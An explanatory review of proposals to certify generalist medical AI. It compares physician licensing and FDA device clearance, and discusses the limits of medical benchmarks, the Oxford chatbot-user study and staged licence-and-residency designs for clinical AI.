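# Clinical certification of generalist medical AI: what it would test, who would run it and how it would be kept current

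## How doctors and medical software are approved today

Generalist medical AI is software that handles many kinds of clinical task and takes open-ended input, such as a typed question about a drug dose, a patient's history, or a scan with a request to explain it. Certifying such a system would mean formally finding that it meets a stated standard of competence for stated tasks. The United States has no national procedure for this. It does have a long-standing route to becoming a practising physician, and rules under which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates drugs and medical devices, lets companies sell medical software. Since 2024, physicians, lawyers and regulators have proposed certifying AI by combining the two. In August 2026, the FDA invited comment on one version of the idea in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative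 AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

### The physician's route

A US physician starts with a degree from an accredited medical school. To accredit a school, an outside body inspects its curriculum, teaching staff and hospital placements. The school assesses its students, usually over four years, the last two spent largely on the wards. But each school grades in its own way, so states need a common measure to decide which graduates to license.

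The American Medical Association (AMA), in *USMLE® Step 1 & 2*, describes the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) as a common evaluation system for people who apply to state medical boards for a licence. The exam has three parts. Step 1 covers the basic sciences behind health, disease and treatment. Step 2 CK ("clinical knowledge") covers what a doctor needs to know to care for patients under supervision, and Step 3 covers what a doctor needs to know to do so unsupervised. According to the USMLE programme, Step 1 has about 280 multiple-choice questions and Step 2 CK about 318, and each takes one day. Step 3 takes two days and has about 412 multiple-choice questions and 13 case simulations, in which the candidate manages a patient on a screen, each with a limit of 10 or 20 minutes.

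The USMLE once included a clinical skills exam with simulated patients. The programme discontinued that exam in 2021, as the study publisher AMBOSS notes in *The United States Medical Licensing Examination*, so no part of the USMLE now tests how candidates interact with a patient in person.

Residency assesses skills that multiple-choice questions can't test and that take years of real cases to observe. New doctors spend three to seven years working in a specialty under senior physicians, who see how they examine people, what they do when a patient's history makes no sense, whether they call for help in time, and how they hand over a patient at the end of a shift. Supervision loosens task by task, so a resident may insert a line into a vein alone long before they may decide alone to send a patient home.

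Supervisors can vouch for a doctor's work, but state medical boards grant the legal right to practise. A board reviews the doctor's degree, USMLE results and residency (at least one year, and more in many states). It also checks identity, criminal record and discipline in other states, which teachers do not. It can later revoke the licence. By law, a licence generally covers all of medicine, so a dermatologist's licence does not rule out surgery.

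Specialty board certification is voluntary, though many hospitals and insurers expect it. A national board for a field such as internal medicine or surgery confirms that the doctor has completed the required residency, then sets its own exam, which tests that field in much more depth than the USMLE does.

A certified specialist still needs permission from each hospital where they want to practice. These permissions, called *privileges*, cover particular kinds of work and are often listed procedure by procedure. Before allowing a surgeon to perform a type of operation, the hospital checks whether the surgeon has done enough of these operations recently and whether it has the equipment and staff to support them. Hospitals commonly review a newcomer's first cases more closely than later ones.

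The checks described so far assess a doctor at a single point in time. Periodic reassessment is meant to catch knowledge that later goes out of date or skill that declines. States renew licences every few years, mostly on proof of continuing education. Hospitals reconsider privileges on a similar cycle and can use their own records of the doctor's cases, and specialty boards require further tests. Reassessment is the least demanding stage, and in most states a doctor can renew a licence for decades without anyone testing clinical skill again.

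The licensing examination is only one part of how doctors are approved, and its designers could leave a great deal out because other people would watch the candidate later. A language model that answers licensing questions well has completed the part of this process that doesn't involve patients.

### How the FDA reviews a device

Medical software goes through a different process, which the FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) describes for the agency's outside advisers. The first step is to decide whether the product is a device. That depends on its *intended use*, meaning the purpose intended by the company responsible for its labeling. The FDA can infer that purpose from the company's claims, the product's design and how the company sells it. A product intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease is a device. Software purely for hospital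 administration or general wellness usually isn't. In 2016, Congress also excluded some software that supports clinicians' decisions, if clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation for themselves.

The FDA sorts medical devices into three risk classes, with controls that get stricter from Class I to Class III. The lowest-risk devices generally need no review before sale. High-risk devices need premarket approval, the most demanding pathway. Many of the devices in between go through the 510(k) process, the FDA's largest premarket programme, which is named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

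Under the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification*, a maker gets clearance for a new device by showing that it is as safe and effective as one already legally on the market, called the *predicate*. Both devices must have the same intended use. If they also have the same technology, that is enough. If the technology differs, it must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the maker has to supply data showing that the new product performs no worse than the older one on either count. A device of low to moderate risk with no predicate goes through a separate pathway called De Novo, and can then serve as the predicate for others.

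Software that flags lung nodules on chest X-rays suits this scheme well. The maker can state its intended use in one sentence, and older products that do the same job can serve as predicates. The input is always a chest X-ray and the output is either a mark on the image or no mark, so the maker can collect a few hundred X-rays, ask radiologists to mark the nodules, and count the software's hits, misses and false alarms. Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, reported a 510(k) clearance for a product of this sort, Chest XRay, which helps detect and locate nodules, collapsed lungs and other abnormalities in the chest. Chest XRay derives from a foundation model, a general-purpose AI model that developers can adapt to many products, but the FDA could still clear it because the finished product performs a limited set of tasks.

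Software also changes more often than most devices. A maker ordinarily needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use, as the National Academies explain in their account of device regulation. But the maker can include a *predetermined change control plan* in its original application and, once the FDA has authorised the plan, make the changes it describes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the expected changes, how the maker will develop, test and release them, and their likely impact. The maker of a nodule detector might plan to retrain it each year on images from new scanners, and to release the new version only if it misses no more nodules than the old one on a fixed test set.

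Even where the scheme fits, a device can be cleared without evidence that it improves patients' health. Of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised, only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and researchers had evaluated just three on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital (Shroff, 2026, *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*). A hospital that buys a cleared nodule detector can reasonably expect it to find nodules about as well as an older product did, but the hospital will seldom know whether patients do better as a result.

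### Generalist medical AI and the device rules

The term "generalist medical AI" comes from Moor, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation models for generalist medical artificial intelligence*, an article in *Nature*. At the time the FDA had approved more than 500 AI models for clinical medicine, most of them for one or two narrow tasks. A model that detects pneumonia on an X-ray, to take their example, could not go on to write the full radiology report. Moor and colleagues used the new term for models that carry out a diverse set of tasks with little or no task-specific labelled data, and they named three capabilities that would set such models apart:

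- A user can give the model a new task by describing it in plain language, without retraining. A doctor might hand it an ultrasound image and ask for the thickness of the gallbladder wall.
- The model accepts and produces varying combinations of text, images, laboratory results and other data.
- It represents medical knowledge formally, so that it can reason through tasks it has not met before and explain its output in accurate medical language.

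In 2023, Moor and colleagues wrote that substantial advances were still needed before one model had all three capabilities, and they expected such models to challenge how regulators validate medical AI. A system that doesn't meet their full definition, such as one that handles only text, can still cause most of the regulatory difficulty, because that difficulty comes mainly from the first capability.

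The clearest case in current use is OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinicians' typed medical questions by drawing on the medical literature. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* summarises a study published in *JAMA* in October 2026, which followed some 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and the clinicians sent about 270 million queries over that time. Just over half of the queries concerned clinical decisions, most often treatment, and many fell outside the clinician's own specialty. The study did not test whether the answers were right. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, as the French-language site iamedicale.org points out in *OpenEvidence* (2026). In December 2026 the company offered all US health systems free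 integration with their electronic health records, according to Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*.

Some systems deal with patients directly, though for a narrower range of uses. The trade publication MedTech Dive describes two. Limbic's AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone, as part of an FDA pilot that exempts companies from premarket authorisation while they collect real-world data. UpDoc uses AI agents to follow up with patients between visits.

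The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component by the time of that article, and none of them was generative, meaning none produced new text or images as its main function. Companies have so far mostly kept to work that does not trigger device rules, such as administrative tools, but a few are seeking authorisation for generative devices. In *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the company announced that status for software that drafts radiology reports. The designation gives a promising device closer attention from the agency during review, but does not permit the company to sell it.

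The problems described in the FDA's 2024 summary begin with intended use. The agency gives the example of a product meant to summarise a conversation between a clinician and a patient. If the model invents a diagnosis that nobody raised, the product has moved from record-keeping into diagnosis, although the company did not intend this. A product's risk class depends on the limits of its use, which are hard to define in advance for a system that takes any question.

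Even when a generative product has the same intended use as an older device (the predicate), the FDA thinks the new technology would probably raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, which rules out substantial equivalence. The maker can still seek De Novo classification or premarket approval, but testing the product for either is difficult. A nodule detector takes one kind of input, whereas users can type anything into a chatbot, and a small change of wording can change the response. The FDA accepts that nobody can reasonably evaluate every possible input.

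Another weakness of change control plans is that they assume the maker of a medical product knows which changes are coming. The maker has usually not built the underlying foundation model, and may have little control over it or knowledge of its training data. If the supplier alters the model, the product may behave differently without its maker having planned any change.

A company can avoid much of this by restricting its product. The FDA suggests controlling inputs and outputs, or confining the model to one topic, so that existing test methods still apply. That is sensible for many products, but the system loses the generality that made it attractive.

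Doctors, like generalist AI, face a wider range of cases than any examiner could test. The medical profession therefore examines a sample of a doctor's knowledge, observes their work for years, and then limits what they may do in a given hospital. This approach appeals to people who want to certify AI. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, argue on such grounds that licensure would be a more reliable framework for clinical AI than the device rules. It is less clear that the analogy holds, because judging the rest of a doctor's work from a sample relies on long experience of how people learn and fail, and there is much less experience of that kind with software.

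### Certification, licence and local privileges

Certification, licensing and local privileges are separate decisions, though debates about AI in medicine often confuse them. Certification is a specialty board's finding that a doctor meets its standard of competence. A licence is the state's legal permission to perform clinical acts. It may depend on certification, but a US doctor can hold one without being board-certified. Local privileges are a hospital's or clinic's permission to do particular work on its premises. A licensed, certified heart surgeon may have privileges for valve replacement at a large teaching hospital but not at a small one nearby that lacks the necessary intensive care beds.

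An AI system could likewise have one of the three without the others. An examining body might certify it as competent to adjust blood-pressure drugs, a state might still forbid it to prescribe without a doctor's signature, and a clinic might decline to use it because its patients are mostly children. Device clearance, a fourth kind of approval, allows a company to market a product for a stated use but does not in itself authorise the product to practise medicine.

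Proposals for certifying generalist medical AI differ over which of these permissions it needs and who should grant them, but all of them must specify what evidence should be enough to let such a system treat patients.

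## What a benchmark score does and does not show

AI companies usually cite benchmark scores to support claims about a model's medical ability. A *static benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with reference answers, and testers score each model on it once. The best known in medicine is MedQA, a bank of multiple-choice questions from licensing exams, including the USMLE.

### Scoring one question

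Vals AI's *MedQA*, a report by a company that tests language models, gives an example. A 27-year-old woman comes to a clinic for a routine check-up. She has a genetic disease that affects a chloride transporter, a protein that moves chloride across cell membranes. She has a history of chronic bronchitis, and her brother has had similar infections and is infertile. The candidate must choose the statement that is most likely true of a vitamin deficiency resulting from her illness:

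- A: It may cause blood vessels to grow into the cornea.
- B: It may cause confusion, paralysis of the eye muscles and unsteady movement.
- C: Eating too many raw eggs may make it worse.
- D: It may lengthen the prothrombin time, a measure of how long blood takes to clot.

The clues suggest cystic fibrosis, which often stops the pancreas from delivering the enzymes that digest fat. Patients then absorb too little of the fat-soluble vitamins, including vitamin K, which the body needs for clotting, so the answer is D. The other options describe shortages of B vitamins, which are water-soluble.

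The tester sends the model the question and the four options and tells it to reply in the form "Answer: [letter]". A script picks out the letter and compares it with the key. Only D earns a point, however good the reasoning given for another letter. The model's score is the percentage of questions it gets right. A human candidate would pass with about 60%.

Even a simple multiple-choice test can give a misleading score. The model Command R+ scored 2.65% in Vals AI's ranking, though guessing among four options would earn about 25%. Vals AI explains that the model struggled to answer in the required form, so the score probably reflects its formatting more than its medical knowledge.

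For several years, MedQA gave developers a common target and a way to measure progress. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, scored 58.47%, just below the passing mark. GPT-4 Turbo later scored 81.99% and GPT-4o 88.16%. The difference would have been of some use to a hospital choosing between those models in 2024.

### Scores in 2026

Newer benchmarks use tasks that look more like clinical work. HealthBench, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, consists of 5,000 conversations about health. Physicians wrote a marking scheme for each conversation, with points for what a good reply should contain, and a language model marks the replies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives results, adjusted for reply length, for a later version called HealthBench Professional.

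MedAgentBench has 300 tasks in a simulated electronic record system containing Stanford Hospital data. AiNews has reported Anthropic's result on the benchmark. *MLCR-AA*, from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, covers questions about the kind of long, fragmented medical records that insurance reviewers read. An answer passes only if it is complete and contradicts nothing in the record.

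| Benchmark | Recent high score | Model | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 96.52% | o1 | Vals AI, April 2026 |
| MedAgentBench | 92.3% | Claude Opus 4.5 | AiNews, early 2026 |
| HealthBench Professional | 63.4% | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| MLCR-AA | 43.9% | Claude Fable 5.2 | Artificial Analysis, November 2026 |

The MedQA figure is the share of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, while the HealthBench figure is the share of points earned on a marking scheme, so the two percentages are not on the same scale. A model that scores 63% on HealthBench Professional has not necessarily given bad advice in 37% of conversations, since it may have lost a few points in nearly all of them.

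Scores on the newer tests have also risen quickly. On the original HealthBench, OpenAI reported 32.0% for GPT-4o, 59.8% for o3 and 67.2% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. A certifier who relied on those scores now would be judging models that few people still use.

### Contamination and saturation

MedQA's questions have been public since 2020, so a model may have been trained on them, which testers call *contamination*. A model that has memorised the answers can score well without being able to handle a new case. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Sun, Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) adds that the field's lack of openness and commercial competition make the problem worse.

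An example from cybersecurity suggests how much contamination might inflate a score. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen those flaws in training, so it built a second test from flaws of the previous three months, where the model scored 39.0%. The newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit, so contamination may not explain the whole drop.

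There is some evidence that models' medical knowledge goes beyond memorised answers. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) wrote ten new patient scenarios so that the models could not have trained on them. Three models from 2024 named a relevant condition in 94.9% of attempts. Memorised exam questions cannot explain that result, although the scenarios described common conditions and a model might do worse with rare ones.

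*Saturation* is easier to demonstrate. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Vals AI archived MedQA for this reason and no longer runs it on new models. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, has the top score, and the next nine models are within 0.7 points of it. On the 2,000 questions Vals AI drew for its baseline, chance alone could move a score of 96% by nearly a point either way, so the order of the top ten is weak evidence of which model is better.

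Harder tests postpone the problem, but perhaps only briefly. When *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the field, the best result on MedAgentBench was 69.67%. Claude Opus 4.5 soon scored above 90%.

### Exam cases and real care

Exam questions are a poor sample of what patients bring to a clinic. The examiner has already supplied the history, removed most of the irrelevant detail and included a correct answer among the options. Gong and colleagues found only three knowledge benchmarks in which "insufficient information" could be a correct answer, although doctors often have to give that answer. They also cite a review of 761 language model evaluations, only 5% of which used data from the care of real patients.

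Of the 39 benchmarks that Gong and colleagues examined, 25 came from North America or Asia. A model that does well on those 25 may still recommend a drug that a rural clinic in Africa can't obtain, or overlook a disease that is common there.

Local cases can correct some of this. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 short written cases drawn from a pool of 5,107 Kenyan scenarios. Physicians rated the answers on 11 aspects, including safety and suitability to the local setting, without knowing who or what had produced them.

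A question with a single right answer also leaves out the order in which a clinician gathers information. Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, give the example of a patient who arrives at an emergency department with abdominal pain. The doctor takes a history, uses it to choose blood tests, uses the results to decide on a scan, and then decides on treatment. A test that scores only the diagnosis would give full credit to a system that reached it by ordering every available scan, or by settling on the first plausible diagnosis and happening to be right.

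This matters most for *agents*, AI systems that gather information, use tools and act on what they find. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues would mark an agent on whether each action made sense at that point and whether it wasted tests or money. The agent would also lose marks for unsafe steps, such as recommending a treatment without checking for contraindications. Because good doctors work in different ways, panels of clinicians would define a range of acceptable paths. The proposal is sensible, but it needs realistic simulated hospitals and a steady supply of expert time, and an agent could still learn to score well without giving better care.

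### Knowledge tests and practice tests

If exam questions overstate models' clinical ability, scores should fall on tests that resemble practice. To measure the difference, Gong and colleagues searched four databases up to the end of August 2025 for studies of language-model benchmarks in clinical medicine. They included studies of any type with full text in English, and excluded non-medical benchmarks and unvalidated ones. From 3,917 records, they identified 39 benchmarks, which they classified as 21 tests of knowledge, 15 tests of practice and three hybrids.

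According to the review, leading models scored 84–90% on the knowledge tests, 45–69% on the practice tests and 40–50% on safety assessments. Gong and colleagues conclude that exam scores are misleading proxies for clinical competence and that autonomous use of these systems is not yet justified.

The figures are less reliable than that conclusion suggests. Gong and colleagues describe a gap of 39 to 45 percentage points, which is the difference between the lowest practice score, 45%, and the two ends of the knowledge range. The gap between the nearest ends of the two ranges is 15 points. In their table of individual results, the best score on a Spanish licensing exam is 69.2%, slightly below the best score on MedAgentBench. The safety figure has a similar problem, since the same table gives an average of 54.7% for the benchmark it comes from, and one specialised medical model scored 91.2%.

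The sorting is debatable as well. Questions from the Swedish licensing exam count as a practice test, and so does DiagnosisArena, a collection of difficult cases from medical journals and the source of the 45% score. Practising physicians averaged 20% on those cases, so the low score reflects the difficulty of the cases rather than models falling short of doctors. Gong and colleagues have low certainty in comparisons across benchmarks because the tests used different models and measures. They also found too little information about the methods of ten of the 39 benchmarks to judge their quality.

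A fairer comparison keeps the cases the same and changes only the format. Gong and colleagues cite one such experiment, in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% when models read a written case to 62.7% when they had to obtain the facts through conversation. This drop is better evidence of a gap than the review's headline figures. The models tested are no longer current, though, and the gap may have since narrowed.

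### The Oxford study of chatbot users

Bean and colleagues, most of them at Oxford, tested what happens when an ordinary person talks to the AI. Three doctors drafted the study's ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action in each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might indicate.

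The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming the conditions that led to the choice. This gave 600 responses per group.

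| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people who used chatbots, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. Working alone, Command R+ named a relevant condition in 90.8% of attempts, although it scored 2.65% in Vals AI's ranking.

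The conversations lost information at two points. A relevant condition came up in only 66–73% of them, partly because users left things out. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of what the model needed. Users then had to choose among the model's suggestions, about two per conversation, of which only 34% were right. Their final choices were hardly better, at 39%. The models were also inconsistent. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, and one was told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

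Bean and colleagues compared users' results with the models' scores on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions and found them largely unrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model acting as a patient, a popular way to make tests more realistic. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios.

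The study's participants were not ill, and people with real symptoms might describe them better or might panic. The scoring also favoured longer lists, because an answer counted as correct if at least one condition it listed was right, and users named only 1.33 conditions on average.

The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at eliciting details that patients leave out. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians judged 3,500 replies to health questions. They rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies above those written by other physicians, and found that the model less often failed to ask for missing context. But the physicians were judging text, and the Oxford participants had often received good text and still chosen wrongly. Repeating the Oxford experiment with a current model would show how much of the problem remains.

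### What the score measures

Sun and colleagues criticise benchmarks using psychometrics, the science of measuring abilities and traits through tests. In psychometrics, a score supports a conclusion about someone only if the test measures a defined trait, called a *construct*, and that trait predicts what the person will do outside the test. A licensing exam can meet this standard reasonably well for doctors, because people who have learned that much medicine have usually picked up related skills too. A language model learns differently, so its knowledge of drug doses may reveal little about whether it would notice that a patient had misunderstood the instructions.

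One complaint about benchmarks is that a total score does not show how a model fails. GPT-4 passed the Japanese medical licensing exam, but language models sometimes chose options on it that a doctor must never choose. A model that makes one such error could get the same total as a model that confuses two harmless rashes.

Testers at Vals AI added sentences containing racial stereotypes to MedQA questions without changing the correct answers. One question described a 71-year-old Black woman with eight months of fatigue, and the added text described her as hostile and distrustful. A model answered that her doctor should measure calcitriol, a form of vitamin D, and gave her presumed diet as one reason. The answer key gave a liver enzyme test to follow up a raised alkaline phosphatase, although many laboratories would regard her level of 100 units per litre as normal. The model scored zero,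 but nobody could tell from that score whether the stereotype or a doubtful key was to blame. The stereotypes clearly did affect results in general, since even o1, which ranked first on MedQA, did significantly worse when testers added them, whichever racial group they concerned.

Combining several benchmarks makes a score even harder to interpret. Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index* in October 2026 with 58 points. Half of the index's weight comes from tests of office work, software use and general reasoning that are not specifically medical. Avoiding invented health facts counts for 10%, so a model whose result on that measure fell by 20 points would lose only two points on the index.

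The other part of the complaint is that a total score does not predict how a model will do on tasks outside the benchmark. *Questioning Our Questions* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) compared benchmark scores with 702 results for 85 models from 168 studies of clinical tasks. Of the 15 benchmarks examined, MedQA had the highest rank correlation with the clinical results, at 0.59. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. MedQA scores predicted performance in diagnosis and treatment better than in communication with patients or overall management.

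MedQA's correlation of 0.59 is useful, but GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, reached 0.54, so much of MedQA's predictive value may come from general ability rather than medical knowledge. Two-thirds of the "clinical" results also came from multiple-choice tests, and the correlation with actual patient care could well be lower.

Sun and colleagues propose starting with constructs, the underlying abilities a test is meant to measure. Researchers can identify these by looking for groups of tasks on which the same models tend to do well or badly. In one analysis of 27 language tasks, three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) accounted for 82% of the variation in models' scores. Experts can also define the abilities in advance, as Google's researchers did when they asked specialists and patient actors to rate the bedside manner of AMIE, a diagnostic chatbot.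 Sun and colleagues expect scores on such constructs to predict performance on unfamiliar tasks, but the 27 tasks were not clinical, so this has yet to be shown in medicine. They also warn that traits defined for people may not apply to machines, which is a problem for any list of competencies, including the one on which the FDA has asked for comment.

### What better benchmarks could repair

Sun and colleagues do not want to abolish benchmarks, which have practical advantages. At the prices Vals AI lists, putting 2,000 questions to GPT-5 Mini would cost about four dollars if each answer were 1,000 tokens (fragments of words) long. Anyone can repeat the test and compare the result with those of other models. Speed matters even more. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant in May, and a tester could run a benchmark on each within a day to check that nothing had got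 worse. Bean and colleagues took eight weeks to collect their data, and the models they tested were out of date by the time they published.

Human testing need not be expensive, however. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, about £2,900 in all, not counting the doctors' and researchers' time.

Better design could repair several of the faults. Private, regularly replaced questions would reduce contamination, but new questions may be easier or harder than the old ones. Psychometricians deal with this through *item response theory*, which estimates the difficulty of each question separately from the ability of whoever answers it. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

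P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. Take a question with b = 1 and a = 1.5. A model with ability 1 has a 50% chance of getting it right, and a model with ability 2 has an 82% chance. Once examiners know the difficulty of their questions, they can drop those that have leaked, add others and still report scores on the same scale. They can also check whether a question that is easy for doctors is unexpectedly hard for models.

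Reporting results in more detail would help to explain failures. MLCR-AA already does this to some extent. Its best pass rate is 43.9%, but its best accuracy score is 98.9% and its best completeness score only 64.8%, so a reviewer knows to look for what a summary has left out. An examiner could likewise count dangerous errors separately, so that correct answers elsewhere could not offset them.

Simulated record systems can test sequences of decisions, and Anthropic considers detailed simulations of medical and scientific tasks the closest guide to real-world usefulness. They may well be the best guide to how an agent handles records and orders, but they cannot show how people respond to what the system tells them. Doctors, too, can fail to benefit from a capable model. In a study cited by Bean and colleagues, physicians with a language model did only marginally better at diagnosis than physicians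 without one, and both did worse than the model alone.

A benchmark score also cannot show whether patients recover sooner or come to harm less often. Researchers have to follow real patients to find out. Simulated patients might one day be used for some conversation tests instead of real ones, but only after someone has shown that they make the same mistakes as real patients, which they did not in the Oxford study.

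## The proposals for staged certification

Since 2024, several groups of physicians, lawyers and regulatory specialists have proposed testing generalist medical AI in stages, beginning with an exam. In most of their designs, a system that passes the exam then works with patients under supervision, as a resident does. If it does well, it receives permission to do particular work, which expires unless renewed. Most of the proposals are short opinion articles in medical journals that do not report a trial of the design, so the case for them rests on the comparison with doctors and on the weaknesses of the medical device rules.

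### An exam and a residency for AI

David Blumenthal, a Harvard physician, and Bakul Patel, who works on digital health regulation at Google, published an early proposal for staged certification in *NEJM AI* in mid-2024. Hayadan's *A new proposal*, an account on an Israeli science site, reports that they thought the US rules for simple decision aids and single-task software did not fit large language models.

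Blumenthal and Patel proposed overseeing generalist medical AI models more like clinicians than like devices. A model would first take tests based on professional licensing exams. It would then advise on real cases for a period, with senior doctors on hand to correct its mistakes. It would repeat both stages after every upgrade. The results would be public so that patients could check them.

The leading model of the time would have passed the exam. In April 2024, three Israeli researchers gave GPT-4 the specialist exams in five fields and compared its results with those of 849 residents. It scored higher than most of them in internal medicine and psychiatry. GPT-3.5, released less than a year before GPT-4, had often failed. Separating safe models from unsafe ones would therefore have depended mostly on the supervised period.

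Repeating everything after each upgrade is the most demanding part of the design. Hayadan estimates that model generations are about eight months apart and doubts that anyone could test a model properly in that time. Releases can now come much faster. OpenAI, for example, released two Instant models between March and May 2026. Unless minor upgrades were exempt, a model might rarely finish its supervised period before its maker replaced it.

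Hayadan also objects that matching a human doctor is too low a standard. A doctor sees a few dozen patients a day at most, whereas one model might advise millions, and a blind spot about one disease would affect all of them. This doesn't quite follow, since those patients would otherwise have seen doctors who also make mistakes, and a model with a lower error rate would do less harm overall. But different doctors tend to make different mistakes, so a second doctor often catches an error that the same model, if consulted again, would probably miss.

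In January 2025, *The Lancet* published *A clinical certification pathway for generalist medical AI systems* (Rajpurkar and Topol, 2025), a one-page article that applied the idea of certification specifically to generalist systems. Rajpurkar and Topol had both helped to write the *Nature* article that named these systems.

### A long-term option for AI agents

Oscar Freyer and three colleagues at Dresden University of Technology were more cautious about the comparison with doctors. Their July 2025 article in *Nature Medicine* concerns agents that carry out whole clinical workflows by themselves. According to TU Dresden's *Autonomous AI agents in healthcare* (2025), they argued that device rules in the United States and Europe assume a narrow product that has human oversight and doesn't change after sale.

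Freyer and colleagues set out several remedies and sorted them by how soon regulators could adopt them:

- **Immediately**, regulators could extend *enforcement discretion*, under which they accept that a product is a medical device but choose not to enforce some of the requirements. They could also classify some systems with a medical purpose as something other than devices.
- **In the medium term**, they could create voluntary alternative pathways that rely less on a single review before sale and more on data from actual use. A product could be sent back to the ordinary pathway in cases of misconduct.
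- **In the long term**, they could qualify agents roughly as they qualify medical professionals. An agent would go through structured training and gain autonomy only after it had performed safely and effectively.

Freyer and colleagues consider the medium-term remedies the most effective and realistic. They are cautious about the *regulatory sandbox*, in which a company tests a product under relaxed rules while a regulator watches closely, because they think it demands too much of regulators for widespread use. The same concern applies to clinician-style training, since an AI residency would make similar demands on senior doctors.

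The immediate remedies have a different weakness. They would let agents into clinics sooner without adding any test of competence, which staged certification is supposed to provide.

### A licence modelled on physician assistants

Eric Bressman, a hospital physician at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed the most complete design in November 2025 with Carmel Shachar, Ariel Stern and Ateev Mehrotra. Congress was then considering the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, which would let AI prescribe drugs without a human signing off. Bressman and colleagues thought independent practice might still be too ambitious. They modeled their design on the licensing of physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who treat patients themselves but often under an agreement with a physician.

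One complaint in the proposals is that the device rules assume a single manufacturer controls the product, as Dattani (2025) explains in *From Software to Practitioner*. With generative AI, one company may build the base model, another may fine-tune it for medicine, and outside suppliers may add plug-ins. When such a product gives a dangerous answer, it can be hard to say which company should have prevented it.

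Under the proposal, a developer would apply for a core licence for the base model and define the competencies the model needed for its intended work. The model would have to reach a minimum level on technical tests of those competencies, which the proposal compares to national board exams. It would then enter a "residency", a supervised pilot in a health system accredited for the purpose.

The licence would specify what the model may do, for which patients and with how much independence, and how closely a clinician must supervise each function. Within those limits, each hospital's AI committee would decide what to allow locally. If a model were licensed to interpret CT scans and suggest drug doses for adults, a hospital could allow it to read scans but not to suggest doses, and no hospital could use it for children.

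Every year, the developer would rerun updated benchmarks for each competency and report how the model had performed in clinical use. A disciplinary board would take complaints and could put a model on probation, demand a fix, or suspend or revoke its licence. A public database would record the board's actions. Legal liability would shift from clinicians and hospitals towards developers as a model gained independence.

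The base model may not be the right thing to license. Fine-tuning can change how a model answers, and a plug-in can supply it with wrong information, so a finished product might perform worse than the model that passed the tests. Local checks by hospitals would catch some of this, but small hospitals may not have the staff to do them well. Licensing every finished product would be safer but would require many more exams and residencies.

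Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reproduces the article's table of parallels between doctors and AI. The table does not include a pass mark, the length of the residency or the number of cases it would involve. In Awesome Capital's *Should The FDA Require “Clinical Licensure” of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026), a repost of a Medscape article, Bressman says that the framework is not a step-by-step guide and that many details remain to be worked out. Bressman thinks stronger oversight after release may matter most, and that the FDA is not especially good at it.

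### The journal's editorial and other reactions

*JAMA Internal Medicine* published the proposal with an editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, by Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye, three physicians who are also JAMA editors. They called the proposal a "clever thought experiment" and accepted that existing rules can deal adequately with many single-purpose tools. In their view, generative AI is harder to regulate because people use it in so many settings and the models may keep changing.

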